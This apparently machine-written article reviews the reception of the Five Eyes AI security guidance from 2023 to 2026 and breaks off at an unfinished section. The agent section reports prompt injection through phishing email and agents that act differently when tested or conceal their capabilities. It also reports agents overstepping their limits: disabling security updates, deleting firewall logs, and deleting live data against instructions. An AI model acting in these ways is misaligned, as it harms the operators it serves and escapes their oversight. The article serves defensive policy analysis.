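# Reception and criticism of the Five Eyes joint AI security guidance

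## What the agencies published and what force it has

The Five Eyes joint AI security guidance is a series of documents in which the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advise companies and public bodies on securing artificial intelligence. The series began in November 2023 with guidelines for developers of AI systems. By June 2026 it included seven main documents, among them one on AI agents (systems built on an AI model that plan and act through software tools without a person approving each step) and a warning to business leaders about AI-assisted hacking. Security practitioners, vendors, lawyers and policy analysts have welcomed the advice but have also called it toothless. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on who signed the documents and what legal force they have.

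The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that grew out of a 1946 signals-intelligence agreement between Britain and the United States. The other three countries joined over the following decade. Individual agencies write and sign the guidance, though headlines such as Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) attribute it to the alliance as a whole.

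Two of the regular signatories are American. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, looks after the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the country's signals-intelligence service and runs an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The FBI often adds its name. Each of the other countries has a single main agency, and the signature block of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) shows where each one sits:

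- the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC, or NCSC-UK) in Government Communications Headquarters, GCHQ;
- the Australian Cyber Security Centre in the Australian Signals Directorate (hence "ASD's ACSC");
- the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security in the Communications Security Establishment;
- New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) in the Government Communications Security Bureau.

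In four of the five countries, the body that advises business on AI security belongs to an electronic spying service. That gives the advice some of its authority, since such services see attacks that most companies never hear of. It also means that the agencies that published the guidance mostly do not regulate companies.

### Seven documents and their signatories

The UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (the 2023 Guidelines) addressed the providers of AI systems, while the later documents were mostly for those who deploy or use them. CISA described the Australian-led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* as primarily for users and referred developers to the 2023 Guidelines. The next document, CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, was for organisations that run a model somebody else built. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covered the data that AI systems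 learn from and work on. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covered AI in equipment that controls physical processes at sites such as dams and wastewater plants, where a fault can injure people. The two documents of 2026 are *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the agent guidance), from ASD's ACSC, and *The AI shift in cyber risk* (the leaders' statement).

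| Date | Document | Lead | Signatories | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | The 2023 Guidelines | UK NCSC, with CISA | 23 agencies of 18 countries: all the Five Eyes and 13 others | Providers of AI systems | Build security into every stage of an AI system's life |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | ASD's ACSC | All the Five Eyes (for the US: CISA, NSA, FBI), plus Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden | Users of AI systems | Explain six kinds of threat and how to manage them |
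| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | All the Five Eyes and nobody else (for the US: NSA, CISA, FBI) | Organisations running AI that others developed | Protect the system, its data and related services in operation |
| 22 May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | US, UK, Australia, New Zealand; not Canada | Organisations using AI in daily operations, among them defence firms, federal agencies and critical infrastructure | Keep training and operating data accurate and untampered |
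| 3 December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology* | CISA and ASD's ACSC | All the Five Eyes, plus Germany and the Netherlands | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Add AI to industrial systems without losing safety |
| 1 May 2026 | The agent guidance | ASD’s ACSC (first in the list of authors) | All the Five Eyes and nobody else (six agencies) | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Contain the risks of AI agents |
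| 22 June 2026 | The leaders' statement | None named | Heads of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Boards and executives | Get leaders to treat cyber risk as a business risk, now |

Strictly, "Five Eyes guidance" describes only three of the seven documents: the April 2024 document, the agent guidance and the leaders' statement. The Canadian centre did not sign *AI Data Security*. Agencies from outside the alliance also signed the other three. Sixteen of the 23 agencies that signed the 2023 Guidelines come from outside the Five Eyes, from countries including Chile, Estonia, Nigeria and South Korea. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) gives the same totals of 23 agencies and 18 countries. Germany is the only outside country that signed all three of these wider texts. France, Italy and South Korea signed only the first.

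An agency's signature on guidance does not necessarily mean that it helped write it. The UK NCSC's November 2023 press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, presented the 2023 Guidelines as developed in Britain and said that agencies of 17 other countries had agreed to "endorse and co-seal" them, that is, to put their emblems on them. The agent guidance, by contrast, names all six agencies as authors. The acknowledgements in the 2023 Guidelines list 17 outside contributors, including universities, research institutes and companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Any praise from those companies is therefore for a document they helped to draft.

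### Secure by design

The principle of secure by design runs through the series. It means that a product's maker, rather than its user, is mainly responsible for making it secure, from the first design decision on. In the 2023 Guidelines, the UK NCSC and its partners divide this into three commitments: to take ownership of security outcomes for customers, to be radically transparent and accountable, and to organise the company so that security is a top business priority.

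The agencies want the provider of each component to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product usually lacks the visibility or expertise to judge the risks inside that model, and its customers know even less. If the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users what they are accepting and advise them how to use the component safely. Under a related idea, secure by default, a product should arrive with its safest settings already switched on.

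The agencies concede that this takes "significant resources throughout a system's life cycle", but say it spares developers costly redesigns later. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote in June 2026 that both ideas must become "standard practice – not an aspiration", which suggests that after two and a half years they were still not standard practice in many places.

### Who can bind whom

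The 2023 guidance only makes recommendations, and in the later documents the agencies encourage, urge and strongly recommend measures but do not order them. Officials have at times used wording that suggests obligation. At the 2023 launch, Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, spoke of a "historic agreement" and of what developers "must" do, according to the UK NCSC release.

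CISA can issue binding orders. Section 3553(b)(2) of title 44 of the US Code authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to develop "binding operational directives", which CISA's *BOD 19-02*, an older example, defines as a "compulsory direction" to federal agencies. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the power comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and covers the civilian agencies of the executive branch. An executive order in the official archive govinfo makes explicit that the Department of Defense is not covered. A presidential memorandum of January 2022 gave the NSA a similar power over national security systems, such as classified military networks. Both powers apply only within the US government.

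A directive from June 2026 makes the contrast with joint guidance plain. On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on which security flaws agencies must fix first. The law firm Wiley Rein sets out the mechanism in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). An agency asks four questions about each flaw:

1. Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
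2. Do attackers already exploit the flaw?
3. Can they automate the attack?
4. Would it give them total control, or only partial?

If all the answers indicate high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt this timetable.

Twelve days after the directive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, signed the leaders' statement, which, like the directive, asks for faster patching. The statement gives companies no deadline, no test for deciding which flaws to fix first and no consequence for ignoring it. When Andersen released the directive, he could likewise only tell the private sector that CISA "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions", as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports. In December 2026,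 CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert about hackers who use AI agents to automate intrusions. It "urges" organisations to act and points them to Directive 26-04 as a framework for setting priorities. That directive is binding on federal civilian agencies but only advisory for other organisations, such as hospitals.

Joint guidance cannot bind private firms because the agencies have no power to make it binding. The American power to issue directives covers only the federal government. The other agencies have their own roles under British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand law, but any that have powers at home must still invoke them, and they invoke none in a joint recommendation. Publishing alongside CISA also gives the UK NCSC no authority over a developer in California. Even readers whom CISA could bind receive these texts as advice.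 *AI Data Security* lists federal civilian agencies among its intended readers, yet CISA and the NSA issued it as an information sheet, not a directive.

Government requirements also reach companies through contracts. Directive 26-04 does not apply to federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that suppliers can support compliance, and Wiley Rein expects the requirements to appear in future statements of work. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, announced that it would make matching rules on security flaws mandatory by 7 December. A cloud company that wants federal customers therefore has to meet the substance of a directive that does not apply to it. A government buyer could likewise make joint guidance binding by writing it into a contract, though the force would come from the contract. Wiley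 Rein also warns that people may mistake a timetable for federal agencies for one that every organisation should follow.

Auditors can also follow up a directive. GAO did this with a 2016 directive on vulnerable network devices and found that agencies reported improvements in securing or replacing them. Companies don't have to tell anyone whether they have followed the 2023 Guidelines, which makes it harder to find out whether the advice works.

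### The disclaimer

On the last pages of the agent guidance, ASD's ACSC and its co-authors tell readers that the material is general and that they should not treat it as legal advice or rely on it in any particular circumstance or emergency. They advise readers to seek independent professional advice on important matters. The Australian government and the other agencies "accept no responsibility or liability for any damage, loss or expense" that results from reliance on the guide.

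Clauses like this are routine in government publications and don't imply that the agencies doubt their own advice. In the 2023 Guidelines, UK NCSC and the other authors also provide the information "as is" and exclude liability except where the law requires it. Still, the disclaimer seems at odds with the body of the agent guidance, which calls governance, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". A company that follows the guidance and still suffers a breach is unlikely to recover its losses from the agencies. It also gains no immunity if customers sue, since that would take legislation.

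### Advice, framework and law

Critics often measure the joint guidance against three other texts, and these differ in kind as well as in content.

The **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** (NIST AI RMF) is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body with no enforcement role, published it in January 2023. It gives organisations a method for handling the risks of AI under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers harms such as unfairness as well as security. NSA and its co-authors arranged the advice in *AI Data Security* by the framework's six stages in the life of an AI system.

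The **Secure Software Development Framework** (SSDF), also from NIST, is a set of practices for writing secure software of any kind, from preparing staff and tools to fixing flaws after release. It too is voluntary unless a contract or rule requires it. The 2023 Guidelines say they are closely aligned with it, and the agent guidance refers developers to it.

The **EU AI Act** is law. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and EU regulations apply directly in every member state. Its duties depend on what a system is used for or, for general-purpose models, on how capable and widely used the model is. They also apply to foreign companies that sell into the EU. Fines for uses the Act prohibits run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

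## The 2023 guidelines for AI developers: welcomed, and called toothless

The UK NCSC and CISA released the 2023 Guidelines less than four weeks after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Discussion at the summit was largely about "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, whereas the agencies wrote for anyone who builds a product with machine learning. On the day of publication, Claire W explained the NCSC's reasoning in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*: AI was developing quickly, and security often comes second when development is that fast.

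### The advice

The agencies divided their advice into four stages. At the design stage, they advise developers to ask whether the task needs AI at all, work out who might attack the system and what harm would follow, and check the security of any company whose model they use. They also advise developers to treat model files from outside as untrusted code, scanning them and opening them in isolation, because loading such a file can set off hidden commands. The agencies recommend least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access that its task needs. They devote a single bullet point to AI that takes actions, such as changing files, and in it they advise developers to apply "appropriate restrictions".

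The guidelines' advice on development is mostly about keeping track of what the developer has. Developers should track their models, data, prompts and logs, record where the training data came from and how the model might fail, and buy components from verified suppliers. They should also keep a list of their technical debt, the engineering shortcuts that will need fixing later.

In deployment, the main concern is the model itself. An attacker may be able to steal it without breaking in, by sending it queries and using the answers to reconstruct how it works or what data it learned from. The UK NCSC and its partners therefore want controls on the query interface as well as on the servers. They also want security tests before release, including red teaming, in which testers attack the system as a hacker would.

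Once the system is running, the developer watches its outputs for sudden or gradual changes, logs user inputs, and sends out updates automatically. The developer treats a major update like a new version, because new data or prompts can change how the system behaves, and also lets outside researchers look for and report flaws.

At every stage, the 2023 Guidelines place the burden on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under the guidelines, providers should, for example, give customers good audit logs at no extra charge and ideally offer only the safest setting. In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine linked this focus on providers to the American National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for a law to stop software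 makers from disclaiming liability for security flaws. The guidelines had no such law behind them, so they assigned responsibility to providers without making them liable.

The supply-chain advice can also be difficult to follow. The agencies tell developers to hold suppliers to the same security standards they apply to themselves, but Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* points out that the people who maintain free open-source software are not suppliers and owe the developer nothing. If a supplier falls short, the agencies advise the developer to follow its existing risk policies and, for its most critical systems, to be ready to switch to an alternative.

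### Who welcomed it

Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the Guidelines a significant step towards "a truly global, common understanding" of the cyber risks of AI. She was launching her own agency's work, but people outside government made much the same point. Nic Chavez of the database company DataStax said in Techopedia's *World's First Cybersecurity & AI Guidelines* that consulting other countries had led the NCSC to recommendations that were "reasonable, swiftly actionable and strong". Agreement among 18 countries helps a company that sells in several of them, since it can start from one text.

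Gharib Gharibi of the privacy technology firm TripleBlind thought the Guidelines might not apply universally because China had not signed them, although it had endorsed the summit's Bletchley Declaration on AI safety earlier that month. Paul Brucciani of the security firm WithSecure told Professional Security that the EU had not signed either, although agencies from six of its member states had.

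Joseph Carson, chief security scientist at the security company Delinea, praised the Guidelines' definition of scope as "clear and transparent". The agencies use AI to mean machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data without a person programming the rules, and that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. This excludes older systems that follow hand-written rules. Carson also liked the continuity with secure by default, which he had advocated for years. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace told TechRepublic that the Guidelines were "a welcome blueprint".

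Most of these people worked for companies that sell security or data products and benefit when governments tell developers to take security seriously. Their approval is some evidence that the advice was sound, but not that developers would follow it.

### Voluntary advice

Chris Hughes doubted that developers would follow the guidelines. He was chief security adviser at the software security firm Endor Labs and a fellow at CISA, one of the agencies that published them. He approved of the content and saw it as a continuation of CISA's work on secure by design. But he complained in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* that the document was only a recommendation: "It uses the word 'should' I think 51 times." He argued that security costs money and slows products down, and that when firms are racing to market, "people tend to not do what they're not required to do."

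Hughes's count is far off. "Should" appears 14 times in the 2023 Guidelines, and four of those are in the reading list and a section title that appears twice. The agencies wrote most of the advice in the present tense, as if the reader had already complied: "You store critical company digital resources in offline backups." But this wording isn't binding either, so his point still holds.

AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, was harsher. Under the heading "Grandiose and ineffective", it called the Guidelines a "wish list" with no penalties for ignoring it. It also predicted that developers would ignore the advice because they were already taking security seriously. The lack of penalties would hardly matter if all developers did, but those with poor security may be the least likely to read voluntary guidance. Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System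 Development"* predicted, more modestly, that firms would follow the advice inconsistently, as they do with security advice in general.

Several people defended the voluntary approach or saw advantages in it. Brucciani noted that guidelines are quick to produce because they need no legislation. Speed was an advantage in November 2023, when the EU AI Act, with which critics compared the Guidelines, was not yet law. Carson hoped that more governments would endorse the text and that regulation might eventually follow. Hughes himself granted that regulation can be bureaucratic and can "box out younger, disruptive companies", which lack the staff to deal with it.

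He also hoped that some suppliers would use the Guidelines as "a competitive differentiator", and Chavez thought that security was becoming a selling point. This would require customers to be able to tell suppliers that follow the advice from those that only claim to, but the agencies offered no certificate or compliance test. The NCSC and CISA promised to review the Guidelines regularly and asked for feedback on how organisations had implemented them, but nobody was required to respond.

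### Is it too vague?

In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, said he liked the focus on AI but found the text "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". Gharibi feared that organisations would interpret such broad advice differently. By contrast, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, welcomed the Guidelines in its *News Reaction* (2023), partly because they define "specific actions". Some pages of the Guidelines support Thacker's reading and others support Anley's.

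In the part on deployment, the agencies tell developers to compute and share cryptographic hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as they have trained the model. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different string. A developer can give customers a hash of its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A customer who downloads the weights runs the same program and compares the result with the developer's hash. If the two differ, the file has been altered or damaged.

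An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash. A signature guards against this, because the developer makes it with a secret key and customers check it with a matching public one. This works only while the key stays secret, so the agencies call key management essential. Neither method can reveal that the model was bad from the start, since a model trained on poisoned data (data an attacker has corrupted) still gets a valid hash. Still, the developer knows exactly what to do, and an outsider can check whether it was done.

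The guideline "Model the threats to your system", in the design section, is much looser. Developers are to apply "a holistic process" to assess threats, consider what would happen to users and wider society if an AI component failed, and document their decisions. The endnotes list material on threats and attacks from two organisations, OWASP and MITRE. A capable team could use all this to list likely attackers, trace how each might reach the training data or the prompts, and choose its defences accordingly, but a team that had never modelled threats would not know where to begin. The agencies set no minimum list of threats and no test of when the work is complete, so a firm could spend three months or an afternoon on it and truthfully report that it had done it.

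The Guidelines could have been a little more precise. When the British government turned them into a draft code of practice, published in DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, it asked developers for a document that customers can at least ask to see, listing attackers' motives and possible routes of attack.

The same weakness ran through most of the advice then available. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), a review commissioned by the British government, covered 67 publications, including the 2023 Guidelines, and found more advice on what to do than on how to do it. Garraghan runs Mindgard, an AI security company, and expected security products to help fill the gap, so he had a commercial interest in the finding. But his figures also suggest that the agencies had too little evidence to write a detailed manual with much confidence. He found only 23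 reported incidents or demonstrated attacks involving AI systems in real use, and fewer than 30 per cent of those were actual incidents. Researchers had tested most technical defences only in the laboratory.

Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, looked specifically for advice on how to fit AI components securely into the architecture of larger software systems. They searched the publications of 20 organisations, picked out 42 promising documents and found no such advice in any of them, a result they called "worrying". Two of the 42 came from the NCSC, but the researchers do not identify them. The 2023 Guidelines do contain some architectural advice, such as isolating imported models, so the researchers either did not include the Guidelines or did not consider this advice enough.

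### How much was new

Hughes thought the Guidelines useful to organisations just starting with AI, but not "very helpful for enterprises and other organisations that already have decent security". Garraghan's review gives this view some support. He lists the Guidelines as a source for eleven of his 45 recommendations. Seven of those eleven are organisational measures such as staff training, access control and documentation, and he regards many such measures as conventional security practice.

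A good security team in 2023 would have known about backups and access control, but it may well have known less about protecting prompts or about attackers who copy a model by querying it. Data scientists were often less familiar with basic security, and Garraghan suggests that much writing on AI security repeats basic material for their benefit. The agencies addressed both groups in one text, so some of the advice was bound to be familiar. Hughes's objection is fair for the mature companies he had in mind, but even they could learn something from the parts on machine learning.

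### Reasonable security

Davis Wright Tremaine thought the Guidelines could acquire legal weight without any new law. Many US state and federal laws require companies to protect their systems and data with "reasonable" or "appropriate" security but do not list the measures. After a breach, a regulator can judge whether a company's precautions were adequate by comparing them with what experts recommended at the time. The firm wrote that what counts as reasonable for AI was "largely unanswered", and that regulators might take the 2023 Guidelines as a baseline. A company that had ignored them would then have to justify its decision, even though the Guidelines were voluntary.

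Vagueness would make the guidelines harder to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the US, has brought data security cases for two decades. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, recounts how a federal appeals court found the FTC's order against LabMD too vague to enforce. The agency's orders have been more specific since. An order to publish hashes of model files would probably be specific enough to enforce, but an order to apply "a holistic process" might not be.

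No enforcement action or court case that uses the 2023 Guidelines in this way has come to light, though a citation in a court filing could easily go unnoticed. The nearest cases are about other things. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC accused Illusory Systems of failing to use reasonable software development practices, but the flaw was in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes AI enforcement risks that arise from marketing, such as productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements. A supplier that takes up Hughes's idea and advertises its compliance could face a similar risk, because falsely claiming to follow voluntary guidance can still be deceptive.

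Lawyers can also turn to other texts. *AI Meets HIPAA Security* (Leopard and Badger, 2025), which advises health care providers on a proposed US rule that would bring AI into their security checks, names the NIST AI RMF as an example of best practice and does not mention the Guidelines. The principle behind the Guidelines, secure by design, has spread further. Hunton's *FTC Provides Recommendations on Preventing and Mitigating Cyber Risks in Developing AI* reports that the FTC has urged companies to apply it when they develop software. Davis Wright Tremaine's argument remains plausible, but it is still a prediction.

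### The documents of 2024 and 2025

The later documents provoked much less argument. SecurityWeek's *Five Eyes Agencies Release New AI Security Guidance* reported that in April 2024 the agencies advised organisations that run other companies' AI to prefer systems that are secure by design. This advice put some pressure on developers through their customers. The commenters in Security Boulevard's *AI Adoption Prompts Security Advisory from NSA* (2024) all worked for security vendors, and none criticised the guidance. Stephen Kowski of SlashNext, for instance, recommended phishing detection, which his company sells.

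*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, partly answered the complaint about vagueness by naming particular encryption standards and recommending that organisations have suppliers formally certify that their data is free from compromise. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association called it "a must-read" for health care leaders. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) turned it into steps for clients, such as auditing existing AI projects for data of unknown origin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) advised companies to review the guidance carefully but observed that its practices "are not specific to AI". It did not repeat the firm's earlier suggestion that regulators might use such advice as a legal baseline.

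## The 2026 guidance on AI agents and the warning to business leaders

The 2023 Guidelines covered AI that takes actions in a single bullet point. The agent guidance published on 1 May 2026 by ASD's ACSC and its five partners devoted about 30 pages to it, because agents were by then in use in critical infrastructure and defence. Seven weeks later, the heads of the same agencies addressed attackers' use of AI in the leaders' statement. Readers argued about the remedies in the two 2026 documents, but few disputed the dangers described in either one.

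### Five kinds of risk

An agent shares the weaknesses of the large language model inside it, the same kind of AI that runs chatbots. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. This can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it might make an agent that monitors a mailbox download malware by following instructions in a phishing email.

The agencies sort the dangers into five kinds, starting with privilege. An agent can do as much damage as its access permits, and organisations often grant too much: a calendar bot may be able to read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Someone with few rights can then get the agent to do what they could not do themselves, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. Nobody notices because the logs show a trusted agent doing permitted things.

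Design and configuration risks come from mistakes made before the agent starts work. Some systems check an agent's permissions only at start-up and rely on the result from then on. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent includes a poorly vetted third-party scheduling component. An attacker takes over the component and uses the agent's old permissions to get at customer accounts. The attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them from the customer-support agent.

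An agent can also do harm without an attacker, which the agencies class as a behaviour risk. An agent told to keep a server running for as long as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Agents may also behave differently when tested, and some AI systems have hidden what they can do. Behaviour risks also include deliberate manipulation. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs patches to clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

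Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another. If one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it as true, the error spreads. Agents also choose tools by reading their descriptions, and a persuasive description can make them more likely to choose a malicious tool.

The last kind concerns accountability. If several agents jointly approve a payment by mistake, investigators may be unable to tell which one was at fault. The logs are long, repetitive and scattered. Replaying the incident may not help either, because the same prompt can produce a different action the next time.

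### Low-risk tasks only, or first?

The guidance is strictest in its introduction, where the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They suggest that companies consider dropping a repetitive task instead of automating it. Until standards and tests mature, they want companies to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment before efficiency.

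Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes an incident that shows why reversibility matters. An agent at a technology company deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, although it had been instructed not to guess or run destructive commands. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, the data would not have been lost, and a backup the agent could not access would have limited the damage.

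In the conclusion of the guidance, however, the agencies advise companies to deploy agents step by step, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", rather than to use them only for such tasks. Elsewhere they explain how to increase an agent's independence gradually, how to keep high-risk agents apart from others, and how to authorise "high stakes" actions, for which several agents and a person must all agree. A company that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have no high-risk agents to keep apart, though some of these controls would still make sense, since an agent can turn a harmless task into a dangerous action, as the patching agent did.

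Law firms passed the ambiguity on to their clients. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) repeats the "only", then describes starting with lower-risk tasks and giving agents more autonomy as controls mature. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) mentions just the starting point. A bank that wants an agent to approve loans would be ignoring the advice on the strict reading, but on the other it might have reached a later stage. The agencies may have meant that "only" applies for now, but they don't say so. They also don't define low risk. They ask each organisation to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but set no thresholds.

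A company that wants to go beyond low-risk tasks also needs a way to tell that its agent is ready. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation for this, but admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Small changes in wording can alter a test's result, and tests capture only part of what happens in real use. The agencies deserve credit for the admission, but it undermines their advice on gradual autonomy, because companies would be extending an agent's powers based on tests that the agencies don't trust. It also makes their emphasis on containment easier to understand, since containment limits the damage even when the tests were wrong.

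### How the press, lawyers and Forrester read it

Much of the press took the agent guidance as a call to slow down. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarized the advice as using agents "only where strictly necessary". Simon Sharwood's headline in The Register, listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur in *Five Eyes agencies caution against rapid agentic AI adoption due to risks*, said "spook shops" were warning that agents were too wonky for a rapid rollout. ITPro's wording is stricter than the agencies' advice, which set a limit on risk, and plenty of low-risk work is not strictly necessary.

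CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* gives a calmer account. Its reporter took the main message to be that agents need no new security discipline and that companies should apply their existing rules, such as least privilege, to agents. The less careful subheading says the agencies warned that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. The agencies wrote that organisations "often" grant permissions too broadly, and they cited no survey.

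The advisory firm Forrester found the guidance sound but incomplete. Its article *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* states that the guidance "Names The Problem" and that AEGIS, a framework of 39 controls in six areas, shows how to solve it. Forrester had a clear commercial interest in finding a gap, since AEGIS is its own framework and the article ends by inviting clients to request a session about it.

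Its complaint is only partly fair. Mayer Brown counted more than 100 recommendations, and some are precise enough for an auditor to check. For example, agents should prove their identity to each other with encryption certificates before they exchange data. They should have no write access to logs, and any request to delete logs should require a person's approval. Others are as loose as the worst of the 2023 Guidelines. "Implement and maintain governance policies to manage autonomous agents" specifies almost nothing about what the policies should contain. Forrester also presents AEGIS as filling the gap left by immature evaluation methods, but a company cannot tell from a list of controls whether its own controls work.

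Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* credits the agencies with providing a neutral text. According to the publication, companies had struggled to govern their agents because they lacked one. It also took the guidance as a sign that governments now expected more of companies.

The law firms, which sell advice on such matters, were more guarded about what clients should do. Mayer Brown thought the guidance might shape regulation and industry standards, and advised companies to consider the recommendations alongside other business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. This is much softer than the advice of the agencies, which had asked companies to put containment ahead of efficiency. Crowell & Moring suggested that companies check their agents against published lists of threats before deployment,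 partly to create a "defensible record" that they had considered the risks.

### How companies and governments use agents

By late 2026, many large companies had gone beyond trials. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents survey results for McKinsey, a consultancy that earns money from helping companies adopt AI. Of the respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40 per cent reported scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures don't measure how risky the agents' tasks are.

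A VentureBeat survey from August bears more directly on risk. It asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents about "production" changes, meaning changes to the live systems a business runs on. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of respondents already let some of these changes go ahead on automated test results alone, with no human review, or were building systems to allow it within a year. Some of the changes may be trivial, but a bad one can take down a service for every customer, and the agencies consider this kind of evidence unreliable.

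The figure had been 75 per cent in July, so companies seem to have moved towards the agencies' position. Plumb links the findings to unresolved gaps in the systems companies use to judge whether agents are reliable, not to the guidance. A fall that large within a month may also be partly due to differences in who responded each time.

Governments haven't kept to a cautious pace either. Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reports that nearly 200 agents were already running autonomously at the agency, which supports American combat forces. Staff across the US defence department have deployed more than half a million custom agents, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a piece sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool staff use to build them. The department includes the NSA, a co-author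 of the agent guidance. These counts don't show how risky the agents' work is, and many agents may do nothing more dangerous than summarise documents. Still, the sponsored piece promises to turn institutional knowledge into "operational intelligence", which sounds like sensitive work.

The agencies call human oversight "not optional", but it requires staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If oversight is a prerequisite, a department that cannot staff it should not run systems that need it, but the guidance does not oblige the department to draw that conclusion.

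The low-risk limit, read strictly, therefore fits current practice poorly, though that doesn't make it bad advice. Crowell & Moring cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, and a finding that only 13 per cent of organisations think they govern their agents adequately. No company could have a person check everything 150,000 agents do. The agencies' narrower rule, that a person must approve high-impact actions, is more realistic, provided the company keeps such actions rare.

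### Five steps for executives

The leaders' statement is three pages long and much simpler. In it, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies predict that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within months. AI already lets less skilled people attack, they write, and it shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers. They ask boards to treat cyber security as their own responsibility and to make sure that defences will hold in a real incident. The practical advice consists of five steps:

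1. Reduce exposure by limiting access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need them.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with legacy systems, particularly old ones that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
5. Prepare for incidents by testing response plans and training staff, on the assumption that breaches will occur.

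The agency heads acknowledge that "these actions are not new, but are now urgent." They also recommend that defenders use AI in their security operations because attackers already use it. That advice would have looked odd in a list of basics a few years earlier.

### Is old advice a fault?

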